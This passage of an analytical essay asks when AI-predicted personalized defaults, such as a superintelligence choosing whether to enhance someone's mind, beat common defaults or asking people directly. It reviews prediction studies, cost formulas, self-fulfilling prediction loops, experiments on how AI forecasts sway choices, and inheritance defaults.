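| Final side of a bet (Yang and colleagues) | Exact matches | 53.1% | 73.2% |
| Next trade (Yang and colleagues) | Exact matches | 52.9% | 75.4% |
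| Answers in 19 new studies (Peng and colleagues) | Closeness | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| Dilemmas (Su and colleagues) | Almost all exact matches | 39.2% | 40.0% |

In the permissions row, the model without the record still had the user's demographics and attitudes.

Predictions improved a lot when they used records of a person's earlier decisions of the same kind, and very little when they used general information about the person. This isn't conclusive, because the studies also used different people, questions and models. The best support comes from the permissions study, in which Wu and colleagues tried both kinds of information on the same people. A handful of past decisions helped a lot in predicting what these people would share, but their attitudes to privacy were of little use.

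### Missing evidence and missing skill

Whether a superintelligence would do much better than these models depends on why they fail. A model can mispredict someone's choice because the person's data don't contain the necessary information, or because the model failed to use information that was there.

Suppose 100 people have identical records, and 60 of them would choose A while 40 would choose B. However intelligent a model is, it has no basis for treating them differently, so the best it can do is predict A for everyone and get 60 right. Only more information about the people can fix the other 40 errors. If a worse model gets only 50 right, a more intelligent one could fix the 10 extra errors using the same records.

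Real people never have identical records, so researchers have to estimate how many errors are of each kind. Su and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 453 wrong predictions alongside the interview and the person's real answer. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the option the person chose from the others. In the other 15%, the predictor had overlooked a relevant passage, failed to connect several passages, or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage.

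If a perfect reader had corrected every error in that 15% and changed nothing else, accuracy on the questions in the audit would have risen from 42% to 51%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the predictions would still be wrong about half the time.

The 85% isn't a hard limit, though. No human checked the audit, although an OpenAI model that repeated it put the share higher, at about 90%. The auditor also counted evidence as missing when a person's answer contradicted values they had stated in the interview, even though the evidence existed but was misleading. And it could only report what it noticed. A superintelligence might learn something from a person's choice of words, or from what they avoided talking about, that no current model would recognize as evidence, so some of the evidence counted as missing may have been there.

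Su and colleagues also ran an audit in which the auditor saw neither the real answers nor the predictions. In about half the cases, the auditor found relevant evidence in what people had said about themselves, and picked the option that the evidence seemed to favor. These picks were right in 35% of those cases, while the most common answer among other people was right in 48% of them.

That may not count against relying on Mara's statement that she would never alter her brain, because most of the evidence in the interviews was indirect, such as a general remark about valuing honesty. The auditor found an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question in only 9 of the 782 cases. Mara's record contains one, so it is better evidence than the interviews offered in nearly all of those cases, at least if she understood what she was ruling out.

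Peng and colleagues also tested the limits of their records by training a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers per person, plus other participants' real answers to each new question, which the twins never had. Even with 650 participants to learn from, the model's correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. If GPT-4.1 had been missing much of the useful information in the records, a model that could learn directly from the right answers should have done far better than the twins. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't produce significantly better results either.

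This suggests that the records contain fairly little information about how people would answer the new questions. It isn't proof, because 650 people is a small sample for learning how 500 answers relate to another one. A superintelligence that had studied millions of people might find patterns that this model couldn't.

Chiron is the best evidence that a model's skill matters too. The language model it was built from scored 0.382 on the 29 domains before special training and 0.504 afterward, using the same records of the people it was predicting. So at least some of the general models' errors came from failing to use information already in those records.

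But Chiron's advantage shrank on four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues had left out of the prediction training, where it scored 0.391 and the other models scored between 0.312 and 0.370. It had probably learned, in part, how people tend to answer particular questionnaires. A superintelligence could learn the same for every question people have ever answered, but that would help less with an enhancement nobody has been offered before. Ye and colleagues add that Chiron treats a person's records as a single undated snapshot, which makes it hard to separate lasting traits from passing states. That seems fixable if the records are dated.

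More capable models should also remove the twins' bias toward technology and their tendency to repeat published experiments, since those errors come from the model, not the person's record.

Some errors may instead occur because the person has no stable answer to predict. Su and colleagues included five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same side in only about a third of the pairs. The two forms weren't identical, so some people may have had good reasons to switch. But if Mara would accept the enhancement when the offer mentions her memory and decline it when the offer mentions her brain, even a superintelligence's perfect predictions of both answers wouldn't show which one should set her default.

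When the evidence really is missing, Su and colleagues suggest asking people about short scenarios that resemble the decision in question, and about their past actions rather than their beliefs. Their own fixed follow-up questions were a step in this direction but didn't help, so they think the scenarios need to resemble the decision more closely. For Mara, that might mean asking if she would take a pill for her memory that she could stop at any time. Her reply would probably be more useful than an hour of conversation about her fears, but by asking, the superintelligence would more or less be making her the offer.

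A more intelligent system could also be better at recognizing when its evidence is insufficient. With the 100 identical records, it would report 60% confidence in A instead of 95%, and whoever sets the defaults could decide whether 60% is good enough. Even for a superintelligence that has read everything Mara ever wrote, the most accurate prediction might be a 60% probability that she would say yes.

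## When a predicted default beats a common default or a direct question

Whether a prediction with a 60% chance of being right is good enough to set someone's default depends on how much a wrong default would harm that person and how well the alternatives would do. Sunstein compares the alternatives by adding up decision costs and error costs. When there are only two options, a short formula gives the total for each arrangement.

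### The formulas

Suppose that everyone in a group will end up with one of two insurance plans, and that each person is better off with one of them. Some of the people who get the wrong plan by default will keep it. Call their share the stay share, *s*, and let *L* be what each of them loses by living with the wrong plan. The others opt out, which costs each of them *c* in time and trouble. On average, then, giving someone the wrong default costs

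*W* = *sL* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

A common default suits a share *m* of the group. A personalized default suits a share *p*, which is the accuracy of the predictions, but gathering the data costs *d* per person, including any loss of privacy. Under active choice, each person spends effort *k* on answering and has a chance *e* of picking the wrong plan, but may also gain something, *v*, from making the choice themselves. The average cost per person is:

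- for a common default, (1 − *m*)*W*;
- for a personalized default, (1 − *p*)*W* + *d*;
- for active choice, *k* + *eL* − *v*.

Say the wrong plan costs $100, opting out costs $2, and half the people with the wrong default keep it, so *W* is $51. The common default suits 60% of people, and the model predicts correctly for 85%. Answering takes $5 worth of effort, and 5% of people answer wrongly. For simplicity, *d* and *v* are zero. The table shows the results for this case and for one where the wrong plan costs $10,000 and nothing else changes.

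| Arrangement | Wrong plan costs $100 | Wrong plan costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Common default | $20.40 | $2,000.40 |
| Personalized default | $7.65 | $750.15 |
| Active choice | $10.00 | $505.00 |

The personalized default costs less than asking when the stakes are low, because half the cost of asking is then the effort of answering. When *L* is $10,000, that effort hardly matters, and the better arrangement is the one that leaves fewer people in the wrong plan. Asking leaves 5% there, while the personalized default leaves 7.5% (half of the 15% it gets wrong). The two arrangements cost the same when *L* is $194.

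The personalized default beats the common one whenever *d* is less than (*p* − *m*)*W*. In the $100 case, people could lose up to $12.75 each in privacy and data costs before the common default became the better choice. If the model is no more accurate than the common default, it has no benefit to offset those costs. The organ donation twins, for example, did no better than predicting that everyone was a donor.

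### How accurate the predictions must be

For a personalized default to beat asking, *p* must be greater than

1 − (*k* + *eL* − *v* − *d*) / *W*.

The required accuracy is 80.4% in the $100 case and 89.9% in the $10,000 case. If *L* grows and the other costs don't, those costs become negligible and the required accuracy approaches 1 − *e*/*s*, which here is 1 − 0.05/0.5, or 90%.

If everyone kept whatever default they got, *s* would be 1 and the model would have to be right 95% of the time, as often as people are when they choose for themselves. If half the people with a wrong default switched to the right option, the model could be wrong 10% of the time, twice as often as people are, and still do as well.

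So the stay share matters as much as the accuracy, and it's harder to guess. It may well fall when more is at stake, because people have more reason to opt out. Most employees opted out of the 12% British savings rate, for example. If *s* were 0.2 in the $10,000 case, the personalized default would cost about $300, which is much better than asking. But people can't opt out of a default they never notice, or one they notice only after its effects can't be undone. For an irreversible enhancement, the stay share is effectively 1 once the procedure is over.

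If the predictions are perfect, the personalized default costs only *d*, and asking is better only if *v* is greater than *k* + *eL* − *d*. With free data, choosing for oneself would have to be worth more than $10 in the first case and more than $505 in the second. The threshold rises with the stakes because people sometimes choose wrongly, and a 5% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $500. *v* may rise too, since people care most about making the big decisions themselves, but it's unclear whether anyone could put a dollar figure on it. If the prediction target is the answer the person would give, they can't answer wrongly, so *e* is zero and *v* only has to exceed *k* − *d*, which is $5 in both cases.

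### Asking only when the model is unsure

As with the data-sharing permissions, a choice architect can directly ask only the people whose predictions have low confidence scores. The formula above gives the cutoff once *d* is dropped, because *d* has already been spent by the time the data are collected.

For example, suppose the 85% is an average, and the model's confidence is 97% for six people in ten and 67% for the other four. In the $10,000 case, the cutoff is about 90%, so the choice architect sets defaults for the six, at an average cost of $150 per person, and asks the other four, at $505 per person. The average cost across all ten is $292 per person, compared with $505 for asking everyone and $750 for asking nobody. A prediction about Mara made with 60% confidence would fall below the cutoff in both cases, so the superintelligence should ask her.

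This works only if the confidence scores match the model's actual accuracy. If predictions with 97% confidence scores are right for only 90% of people, defaults for that group cost $500 each and save almost nothing compared with asking.

People whose choices are hard to predict may also find the choice hard to make. If more than about 16% of the uncertain group would answer wrongly, giving them the 67% default would work better than asking. Asking is a good remedy only when the person has information that the model lacks.

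### Minimizing opt-outs

A choice architect may not know *L* or *m*, but can count how many people opt out. Thaler and Sunstein suggested in 2003 that the best default is the one the fewest people opt out of. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, work out when this is right.

Suppose an employer can't tell workers apart and has to set one default pension contribution for all of them, and that changing the contribution takes $30 worth of effort. A worker who judges this correctly will keep any default that loses them less than $30. Losses grow roughly with the square of the distance from the worker's ideal contribution, so the average loss among those who keep the default is a third of the maximum, or $10. On average, these workers lose $10 but save $30 of effort, so the employer should want as many people as possible to keep the default.

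Now suppose that workers exaggerate the effort of switching threefold, for example because the effort comes today and the benefit only in retirement. They then accept losses of up to $90 to stay with the default. These losses average $30, which cancels out the effort they save. If workers exaggerate the effort even more, staying does them more harm than good, and the employer should choose a default so unappealing that most people leave it.

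The result is exact only when opting out takes almost no effort, but it was a fairly good approximation in simulations. When workers differed only in their ideal contribution and three-quarters of them opted out, minimizing opt-outs achieved at least 97.8% of the possible benefit. When only 40% opted out, it achieved about 80% in the worst case, where two contribution rates were popular and the rule picked a default between them. A model that could predict which of the two rates each worker preferred would be especially useful there.

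The plain count also set the default too low when the people who wanted to save the most found it hardest to opt out, because it gave too much weight to workers who could easily have opted out. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell correct this by giving more weight to people who find opting out harder.

When there are only two options, they find that the employer should minimize opt-outs (weighted in this way) however much people exaggerate the effort. But this assumes that opting out is so easy that nearly everyone with the wrong option leaves. If many people stay, how much they lose also matters. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) illustrate this with two levels of protection, Low and High, such as a narrow and a broad warranty. High is worse than Low by 10 for 60% of people and better by 20 for the other 40%. Opting out makes a person worse off by 1.

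If everyone with the wrong default opts out, the average loss is 0.4 under a Low default and 0.6 under a High default, so Low, the majority's option, is the better default. If half of them stay, the average loss is 4.2 under Low and 3.3 under High, so High is better, even though 30% of people opt out of it and only 20% would opt out of Low.

Opt-out counts are an even weaker test of a personalized default. In the insurance example, 7.5% of people opt out. The same share would opt out if the model were right about only a quarter of people and 90% of the rest kept the wrong plan. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell say in a footnote that their results don't apply to people who never opt out, who are the people a bad prediction hurts most.

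### When people don't know which option suits them

In the cases so far, everyone who opts out has a good reason, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar doubt that this is typical. They distinguish the mechanical cost of opting out from the information cost of finding out which option is better. Someone can tick a box on a pension form in a moment, but might need a long session with a financial adviser to learn which box to tick.

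Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that people who lack information may leave a default on a hunch, though most scholars assumed they would stay with it. In 2010, the Federal Reserve set a default that banks would not let customers overdraw with a debit card for a fee. Of the frequent overdrafters the rule was mainly meant to protect, 45% opted out. About 60% of employees leave a pension default of saving nothing, and about as many leave a default of 3%. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think most of these people knew too little to choose well, and call such defaults "slippery".

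In the warranty example, suppose people know the 60/40 split but not which group they belong to. High is then worth 2 more than Low on average (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10), so people who stay uninformed prefer it. If Low is the default, they all pay 1 to switch to High, and 60% of them leave the option that was better for them. If High were the default, they would still end up with High but wouldn't pay to switch.

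The default also affects whether people learn which group they are in. Learning this is worth 6.6 to them under a Low default and 5.4 under a High one, so if it costs 6, they will learn only under Low. Yet they do slightly better under High, with an average benefit of 2 compared with 1.6, because learning under Low gains them only 0.6 after subtracting its cost.

This complicates the formula for active choice, because *k* and *e* depend on each other. Someone who answers without finding out spends almost no effort, picks High, and has a 60% chance of being wrong. Someone who finds out is right but has spent 6 in effort. A quick question therefore keeps both effort and error low mainly for people who already know the answer.

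Personalized defaults can work well here if people keep them, since a model predicts which option suits each person. If it identifies the right option for 85% of each group and everyone keeps the default, the average benefit is 5.9, almost three times what a common High default provides. But if people don't realize that the default was chosen for them personally, those given Low will pay to switch to High, as they did before, and the average benefit falls to 1.43, less than a common High default provides.

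An accurate personalized default helps people who don't know what suits them only if they trust it. But Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar warn that people who treat a default as advice are at risk when whoever set it isn't acting in their interests.

### The cost of asking again and again

A question that takes a few seconds to answer becomes a burden if people face it fifty times a week. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) measured this with cookie banners, which ask visitors to a website whether it may track them. They studied 563 Americans who installed a browser extension. For a week, the extension showed its own banners, with randomly varied designs, and passed people's choices on to the websites where it could.

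When the banner didn't favor any option, 61% accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing, 14% rejected them, and 22% closed the banner without choosing. So even this question had a default, which applied to people who closed the banner. On most American sites, closing the banner means accepting cookies, but 52.2% of participants thought it meant rejecting them.

The experiment also shows how many people can stay with a default even when opting out is easy. On websites the researchers told them to visit, 24% of people rejected cookies when the reject button was in plain view. Hiding the button behind a settings menu, which added about four seconds, lowered that share by 17.8 percentage points.

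People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner while browsing. For someone who visits 53 websites a week and whose time is worth $36 an hour, that adds up to about $4 a week. Farronato and colleagues used a model of people's choices to estimate how much better or worse off people would be under other arrangements, and only the differences between these estimates are meaningful.

| Arrangement | Estimated weekly benefit |
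|---|---|
| Best banner, shown on every site | $2.65 |
| Reject cookies everywhere, for everyone | $4.98 |
| Accept cookies everywhere, for everyone | $5.81 |
| Each person makes one choice for all sites | $6.63 |

Rejecting cookies for everyone beats asking at every site, even though most people don't want this default. The best banner would do as well as a single choice only if people dealt with it in 0.64 seconds. In a later version of *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) calculates that the two would be equal if people valued their time at only $3.10 an hour.

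Farronato and colleagues' estimates show how much a prediction could add, though they didn't test one. Accepting cookies everywhere is the better of the two blanket settings for about 82% of people. The other 18% strongly dislike tracking, and the wrong setting costs them $4.66 a week, compared with about $2 for everyone else. A model that was equally accurate for both groups would therefore do better than accepting cookies for everyone if it was right more than about two-thirds of the time, its data cost nothing, and nobody changed the setting. The simple rule that *p* must exceed *m* fails here because the wrong setting costs one group much more than the other.

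However, even a perfect model would be worth only 82 cents a week more than a default of accepting for everyone. Asking each person once would achieve the same gain, less the time it takes to answer, and seven seconds of that time is worth about 7 cents. Collecting more data to make the prediction could hardly be worthwhile, particularly from people who object to tracking.

It's also hard to say how much they would mind that data collection. In a follow-up survey of Americans and Europeans, Lin found that the value people put on consent tools depended heavily on whether they were asked what they would pay or what payment they would accept. The privacy part of *d* may be just as sensitive to the wording.

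Asking once works well for cookies because choices vary far more from person to person than from site to site. An enhancement offer might come only once, so the seconds it takes to ask Mara hardly matter. Most of her *k* would be the week she spends finding out what the pills do, and a week is short compared with decades of living with a mind she didn't want.

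## How a default can make its own prediction come true

The easiest way for a choice architect to estimate how often personalized defaults are right is to count how many people keep them. But that count also includes people who stay with a wrong default.

### What an acceptance rate measures

Suppose that everyone who gets the right default keeps it. With accuracy *p* and stay share *s*, the share of people who keep their default is

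*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Say that 85% of people keep it. Very different predictors could produce that figure.

| Share who stay with a wrong default (*s*) | Accuracy that gives 85% acceptance (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0% |

A coin toss between two options would be right 50% of the time, while the model in the last row is wrong about everybody. Users accepted 78.7% of recommended phone permissions, but that figure may also overstate how often the recommendations were right. If users accepted every good recommendation and half of the bad ones, only about 57% of the recommendations were good.

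If everyone whose default suits them keeps it, an 85% acceptance rate means that the predictions are right for at most 85% of people. The share could be higher if some people opt out of defaults that suit them, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think people often do when they act on a hunch.

### How kept defaults become data

A record that an employee has plan B usually doesn't show whether they chose it or were given it by default. A model trained on such records treats unchanged defaults as choices.

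Of the 100 people with identical records in the earlier example, 60 would choose A and 40 would choose B. If the system starts them all on B, perhaps because B used to be the common default, the 40 who want B keep it, and if *s* is 0.5, so do 30 of the others. A model trained on the resulting records, 70 with B and 30 with A, will predict B with 70% confidence for the next 100 people of this kind. If the system then starts them on B, 70 will keep it. The forecast will look perfectly calibrated, even though the default is wrong for the 60 who would choose A.

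If the system had started with A, 80 people would have kept it, and the model would have continued to predict A. Each default therefore produces the data that support it, and the default people get depends on which one the system started with. A little inertia is enough, since in this example B looks like the majority's choice once more than a sixth of the people who want A stay with B.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because a million people would show the same 70%. The false confidence can also disable a safeguard in systems that ask people to choose only when a prediction is uncertain. Asking this group at the start might have revealed the mistake, but after a round of defaults the system's confidence may be too high to trigger the question.

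A default for one decision can also distort predictions about others. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, the users had made all their past decisions themselves. If some had been set by default, the system's best evidence would have partly reflected the choices of the people who designed those defaults. Sunstein suggests using someone's privacy choice in health insurance to predict their choices elsewhere. This has the same problem if the person never changed the insurance setting.

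A loop like this could also keep people from changing. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that personality and tastes change throughout adulthood, and worry that algorithms trained on past choices will make people repeat them. Their example is a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps seeing cigarette offers because she has bought so many. If she relapses, the algorithm learns from that purchase too. They call their article speculative and don't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible.

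### Performative prediction and stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower less able to repay.

When data change, the usual response is to keep retraining the model on the latest data. The model has reached a stable point when retraining it on data produced by its own use gives back the same model. Its predictions then fit the world with the model in use, which may differ from the world before the model was used.

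One of their examples is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast rises. If a model starts by forecasting 60%, the chance rises to 63%. The retrained model forecasts 63%, which raises the chance to 63.9%, and the process settles at about 64.3%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads.

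But if error is the squared difference between forecast and result, as in their example, the forecast with the smallest average error is 75%, not 64.3%. With a 75% forecast, the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time, so the forecast is overconfident. It still has a smaller average error because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss from overconfidence.

Something similar could happen with people. If a firm judges its defaults by how many people keep them, it can improve the score by predicting better, which raises *p*, or by making the defaults harder to leave, which raises *s*. The second is often easier. In the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues, hiding the reject button behind a menu was enough to raise *s*.

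Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable models are close to the best ones. Defaults can easily break the first condition, because if the model's estimate of the chance that a person wants B rises from 49% to 51%, everyone in the group gets a different default. Retraining on the 100 people with identical records therefore has two stable points, one that suits 60 of them and one that suits 40, and it will stay at whichever it reaches first.

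*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) has a more hopeful result. Hardt assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model and partly on a "stable signal" that the model can't influence. For instance, how long people watch a video depends on both how prominently the platform displays it and how good it is. Hardt proves that retraining can recover the direction of this signal even when the model's influence is much stronger. When that influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle, adding a penalty that shrinks the predictions each round can make it settle.

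For defaults, the stable signal would be what people want. To use this result, a choice architect would have to give up putting everyone on the likelier option. If the model predicts that 20% of a group want A, a random 20% get A as their default and the rest get B. The share who end up with A is then

(1 − *s*) × (the share who want A) + *s* × (the share predicted to want A).

Suppose that 60% of people want A, that the stay share *s* is 0.5, and that the model starts by predicting 20%. Then 40% end up with A, which becomes the next prediction. The following predictions are 50% and 55%, and they keep approaching 60%. The choice architect can calculate the 60% without waiting for the predictions to reach it. The prediction rose by 20 points and then by 10, and the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.5, is the stay share. With that number, the formula gives 60%. Hardt shows that two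 rounds of retraining are enough to separate signal from influence in this way, provided neither changes between the rounds.

With this method, some people get a default that is probably wrong for them, according to the model. The method also assumes that people who want A are as likely to stay with a wrong default as people who want B. Suppose 80% of those who want A would stay with a wrong default, compared with 20% of those who want B. Retraining then settles on the prediction that 27% want A, when 60% really do. The prediction matches the records in every round, so neither would reveal the mistake. The two groups probably do differ in how often they stay. A system trained on the lower-income employees who stayed with the 12% British savings rate would predict that they prefer to save 12%.

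### When people know about the forecast

This can all happen without people knowing that anyone has predicted their choice. Knowing about the prediction may make them more or less likely to choose the predicted option.

Four experiments with 1,305 people, run between February 2025 and March 2026, tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main task, Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if a predictor forecast that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it forecast that they would take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking Box B alone. But someone who trusts the predictor may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find the $3.

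Some participants learned that a random wheel had made the forecast, and others that an AI had. Over 40% of those facing the AI gave up the dollar. In the two experiments that compared the AI with the wheel, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). If about 43% gave it up with the AI, that ratio implies that about 18% did with the wheel.

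This cost participants 10.7% of what they could have earned if Box B was full, and 42.9% if it was empty. The percentage was lower with a full box because the dollar they gave up was then one of four they could have had, rather than the only one.

The AI didn't have to do much to earn this trust. In one experiment, some participants first chatted with a language model that asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. Its instructions were to make them feel understood and predicted, and to finish by saying that it knew what they would do. These participants were no more likely to leave the dollar than those who had only read that an AI was involved. The effect also appeared in imaginary situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a phone company's AI has already decided whether to offer a customer a cheaper plan, based on a forecast of their data use. The customer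 must then choose whether to claim a free data coupon, though declining it can't affect the AI's decision.

None of these experiments used a real predictor. In the first, for example, the AI forecast "only Box B" for everyone. If an AI really were right about 90% of the people who made each choice, those who took only Box B would average $2.70 and those who took both would average $1.30. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes it rational to leave the dollar, but leaving it would not simply be a mistake about what an AI can do. A superintelligence that predicts well might therefore influence people's choices in this way even if they understood its abilities perfectly.

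In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For 101 of them, the AI always forecast that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The forecast matched 48.5% of choices in the first round and 69.3% in the last. Accuracy rose because participants noticed that Box B was empty and started taking the dollar, which made the forecast come true. The AI had learned nothing about them, though someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have thought it had.

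Personalized defaults could make their own predictions come true. Someone whose default is a small data plan may learn to live within it, until they would choose a small plan themselves. The default then suits them partly because they have adapted to it.

In the Newcomb task, the forecast determined the payoffs, and participants never saw it before choosing. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested what happens when people see a forecast that doesn't affect their payoffs. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Their 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2, to divide. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each person's age, income, religiosity and similar facts to forecast whether they would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and half, or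 more than half.

Some participants then read a sentence such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." The model also made forecasts for the control group, who didn't see them. People who saw their forecast gave 31.5% on average, compared with 35.8% in the control group. They mostly stayed within the range forecast for them and were not significantly more likely than the control group to stray outside it, although Gorny and colleagues had expected people to defy the forecast.

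One possible reason is that people learned from the forecast what was normal. Someone about to split the money equally reads that they will send between 51 and 100 points, and realizes that sending 60 would be normal. If so, a forecast can change behavior without becoming less accurate, because its categories are too broad to reflect the change.

This result calls for caution. The model was right only 61.7% of the time in testing, and about 70% of the earlier gifts fell in the middle range, so forecasting the middle for everyone would probably have been right more often. Participants read only that the model was 85.1% better than a random guess, which makes the model sound more accurate than it was. Some participants learned that a human expert had found the tool unhelpful and had decided not to show them their forecast. They gave even less than the people who saw a forecast, so some of the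 effect may come from hearing about the tool rather than from the forecast.

### Defying a prediction

In psychology, reactance is the urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened. *Beyond Standard Defaults* lists pushy salespeople and unsolicited product recommendations among the triggers of reactance. A forecast of someone's own choice might also trigger it.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Schrift and colleagues, which André and colleagues describe. People picked options they liked less when they believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences, but picked their favorites when they heard that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, so the idea of being predictable seems to have bothered people. They didn't misreport their preferences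 when asked to rank the options instead of choosing one.

Gorny and colleagues describe a related experiment from 1975, in which Hannah and colleagues gave people a personality test and told them that it predicted which of two card designs they would choose. People went against the prediction more often when told that its accuracy was medium or high than when told it was low. The predictions were fake and the choice had no consequences, so people lost nothing by going against the prediction.

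In the dictator game, participants who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire responded to the forecast by giving less than the predicted range, by roughly 3.8 percentage points on average. But giving less also let them keep more, so they may not have been acting only to prove the model wrong. Many of them could have done that just as well by giving more than predicted. Schrift's participants ended up with something they liked less, so their behavior is more convincing as a defense of freedom.

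Belief in a predictor's accuracy made people defy it in 1975 but go along with it in the Newcomb task. This may be because the Newcomb participants hoped to earn $3 by being predictable, while the people choosing between card designs gained nothing from it. A personalized default probably falls somewhere in between, since accepting it saves effort.

Telling people that a default is personalized may help them trust it, but reactance could also drive some of them away from an option they would otherwise have chosen. If someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever they hear, even a very intelligent predictor can't correctly tell them which of two options they will choose, though it can still be right if they never see the forecast.

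### How to test the predictions

To measure the predictions' accuracy, a choice architect has to observe some people whose choices the predictions can't affect. The simplest way is to ask a random sample of people to choose without a default. Suppose 85% of customers keep their personalized default, but the predictions match only 70% of the choices made by 400 randomly selected customers who have no default. Accuracy is then about 70%, give or take 4 or 5 points, and the acceptance formula gives a stay share of about 0.5.

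The people the system asks have to be chosen at random. If it asks only people it is unsure about, their answers show only how well it predicts hard cases. The people it asks also have to answer, because those who ignore a question, like those who closed the cookie banner without choosing, would probably keep any default.

The system should also seal each forecast by recording it before the person chooses and hiding it from them and from anyone who might steer them. Otherwise, someone could adjust the forecast to fit the answer, or the forecast could influence the answer. The control group in the dictator game worked this way. But sealing is useless if the forecast still sets the default, because the default has its effect whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Nothing else the person cares about should depend on the forecast either. In the Newcomb task, the forecasts were sealed until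 people had chosen, but they still affected choices because they determined what was in the box.

It also helps to look at more than the share of correct forecasts. In the dictator game, the average amount people gave fell by more than a tenth, but the share of correct forecasts did not show this.

Another test is to give a few randomly chosen people the opposite of their predicted default. If the predictions are right for 70% of people and *s* is 0.5, 85% keep the predicted default and 65% keep the opposite one. If the predictions are right for 85% and nobody stays with a wrong default, 85% still keep the predicted default, but only 15% keep the opposite one. As long as people are equally likely to stay with a wrong default whichever option it is, the two acceptance rates add up to 1 + *s*, so the choice architect can work out the stay share, and then the accuracy, without asking anyone.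 But the test deliberately gives people what is probably the wrong default, which may be acceptable for an app's color scheme but would be indefensible for an irreversible enhancement.

Marking which outcomes came from a default is useful, but leaving those outcomes out of the training data creates a new error. Among the 100 people who started on B, only the 30 who switched to A acted, so a model trained on them alone would predict that everybody wants A. Data from a random group that had to choose would include people who want A and people who want B in the right proportions. The choice architect would need to keep drawing such groups, because people change and every retrained model sets different defaults.

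A superintelligence could run this test for an enhancement by sealing its forecasts and then offering the enhancement to a random sample of people. It would learn how well it predicts what people say when asked, but not whether they would give the same answer after a week to consider the facts. Once the defaults were in place, it couldn't learn much from people like Mara. If it made enhancement her default and she left the notice unopened, as she does with most notices, she would be counted as having accepted.

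## Predictions for people who cannot answer

The superintelligence could check its forecast of Mara's answer by asking her. Nobody can ask a dead woman who should have her house, or a patient in a coma whether to stop a treatment, yet somebody has to decide. The two most developed proposals for personalized defaults deal with such people. The case for prediction is stronger here than elsewhere because the main alternative, asking the person, isn't available.

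### Dividing an estate without a will

When someone dies without a will, the law divides their property among their relatives by a fixed formula. The formula is a common default. Anyone can opt out by writing a will, but most people never do, partly because it means thinking about their own death.

The law professors Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, propose an inheritance formula that varies from person to person. They start from studies of wills. Among married parents, 55% of fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of mothers. Husbands left 80% of their property to their wives, while wives left 40% to their husbands. This is probably because men remarry more often, so a mother has more reason to fear that her money will end up with the children of a second marriage.

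The simplest version of the proposal, with one default for men and another for women, would help only a little. Suppose there are equal numbers of married fathers and mothers, and the only options are to leave everything to the spouse or to split it with the children in some standard way. If the split is everyone's default, it suits 45% of fathers and 66% of mothers, or 55.5% on average. Giving fathers the other default raises the average to 60.5%, so five more people in every hundred get what they wanted and about 40 still don't.

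Porat and Strahilevitz would also use facts like wealth, health, occupation and the children's ages. In their most ambitious version, a court would study what the dead person bought and did, find people who behaved similarly and wrote wills, and copy the choices of these "guinea pigs", as Porat and Strahilevitz call them. For defaults in general, they suggest that the government pay a million Americans to consider their options carefully, with plenty of information and time, and then give everyone else the choices of the guinea pigs most like them. The predictions would then be based on deliberate decisions rather than on defaults that people had left unchanged.

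Existing wills are a weaker source for these predictions, because people who write wills may want different things from people who don't. Porat and Strahilevitz acknowledge in a footnote that they assume the two groups want the same things, and that this should be tested. People who die without a will tend to be younger and poorer. Goldin and Reck faced the same problem when inferring what employees who kept the pension default wanted. Using paid participants would solve the problem only if they included people who would otherwise never have written a will.

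The evidence may also be out of date. One of the studies behind the figures covers inheritance in Sacramento from 1890 to 1984. Porat and Strahilevitz defend separate rules for men and women only as long as the two groups' preferences differ.

### Gaming, stereotypes and privacy

A Canadian credit card company found that customers who bought carbon monoxide detectors, or felt pads for the legs of their furniture, were unusually likely to repay their debts. Once this became public, these purchases predicted repayment much less well, because anyone who wanted a mortgage could buy felt pads. If people's purchases determine their legal defaults, they may change what they buy to get better defaults.

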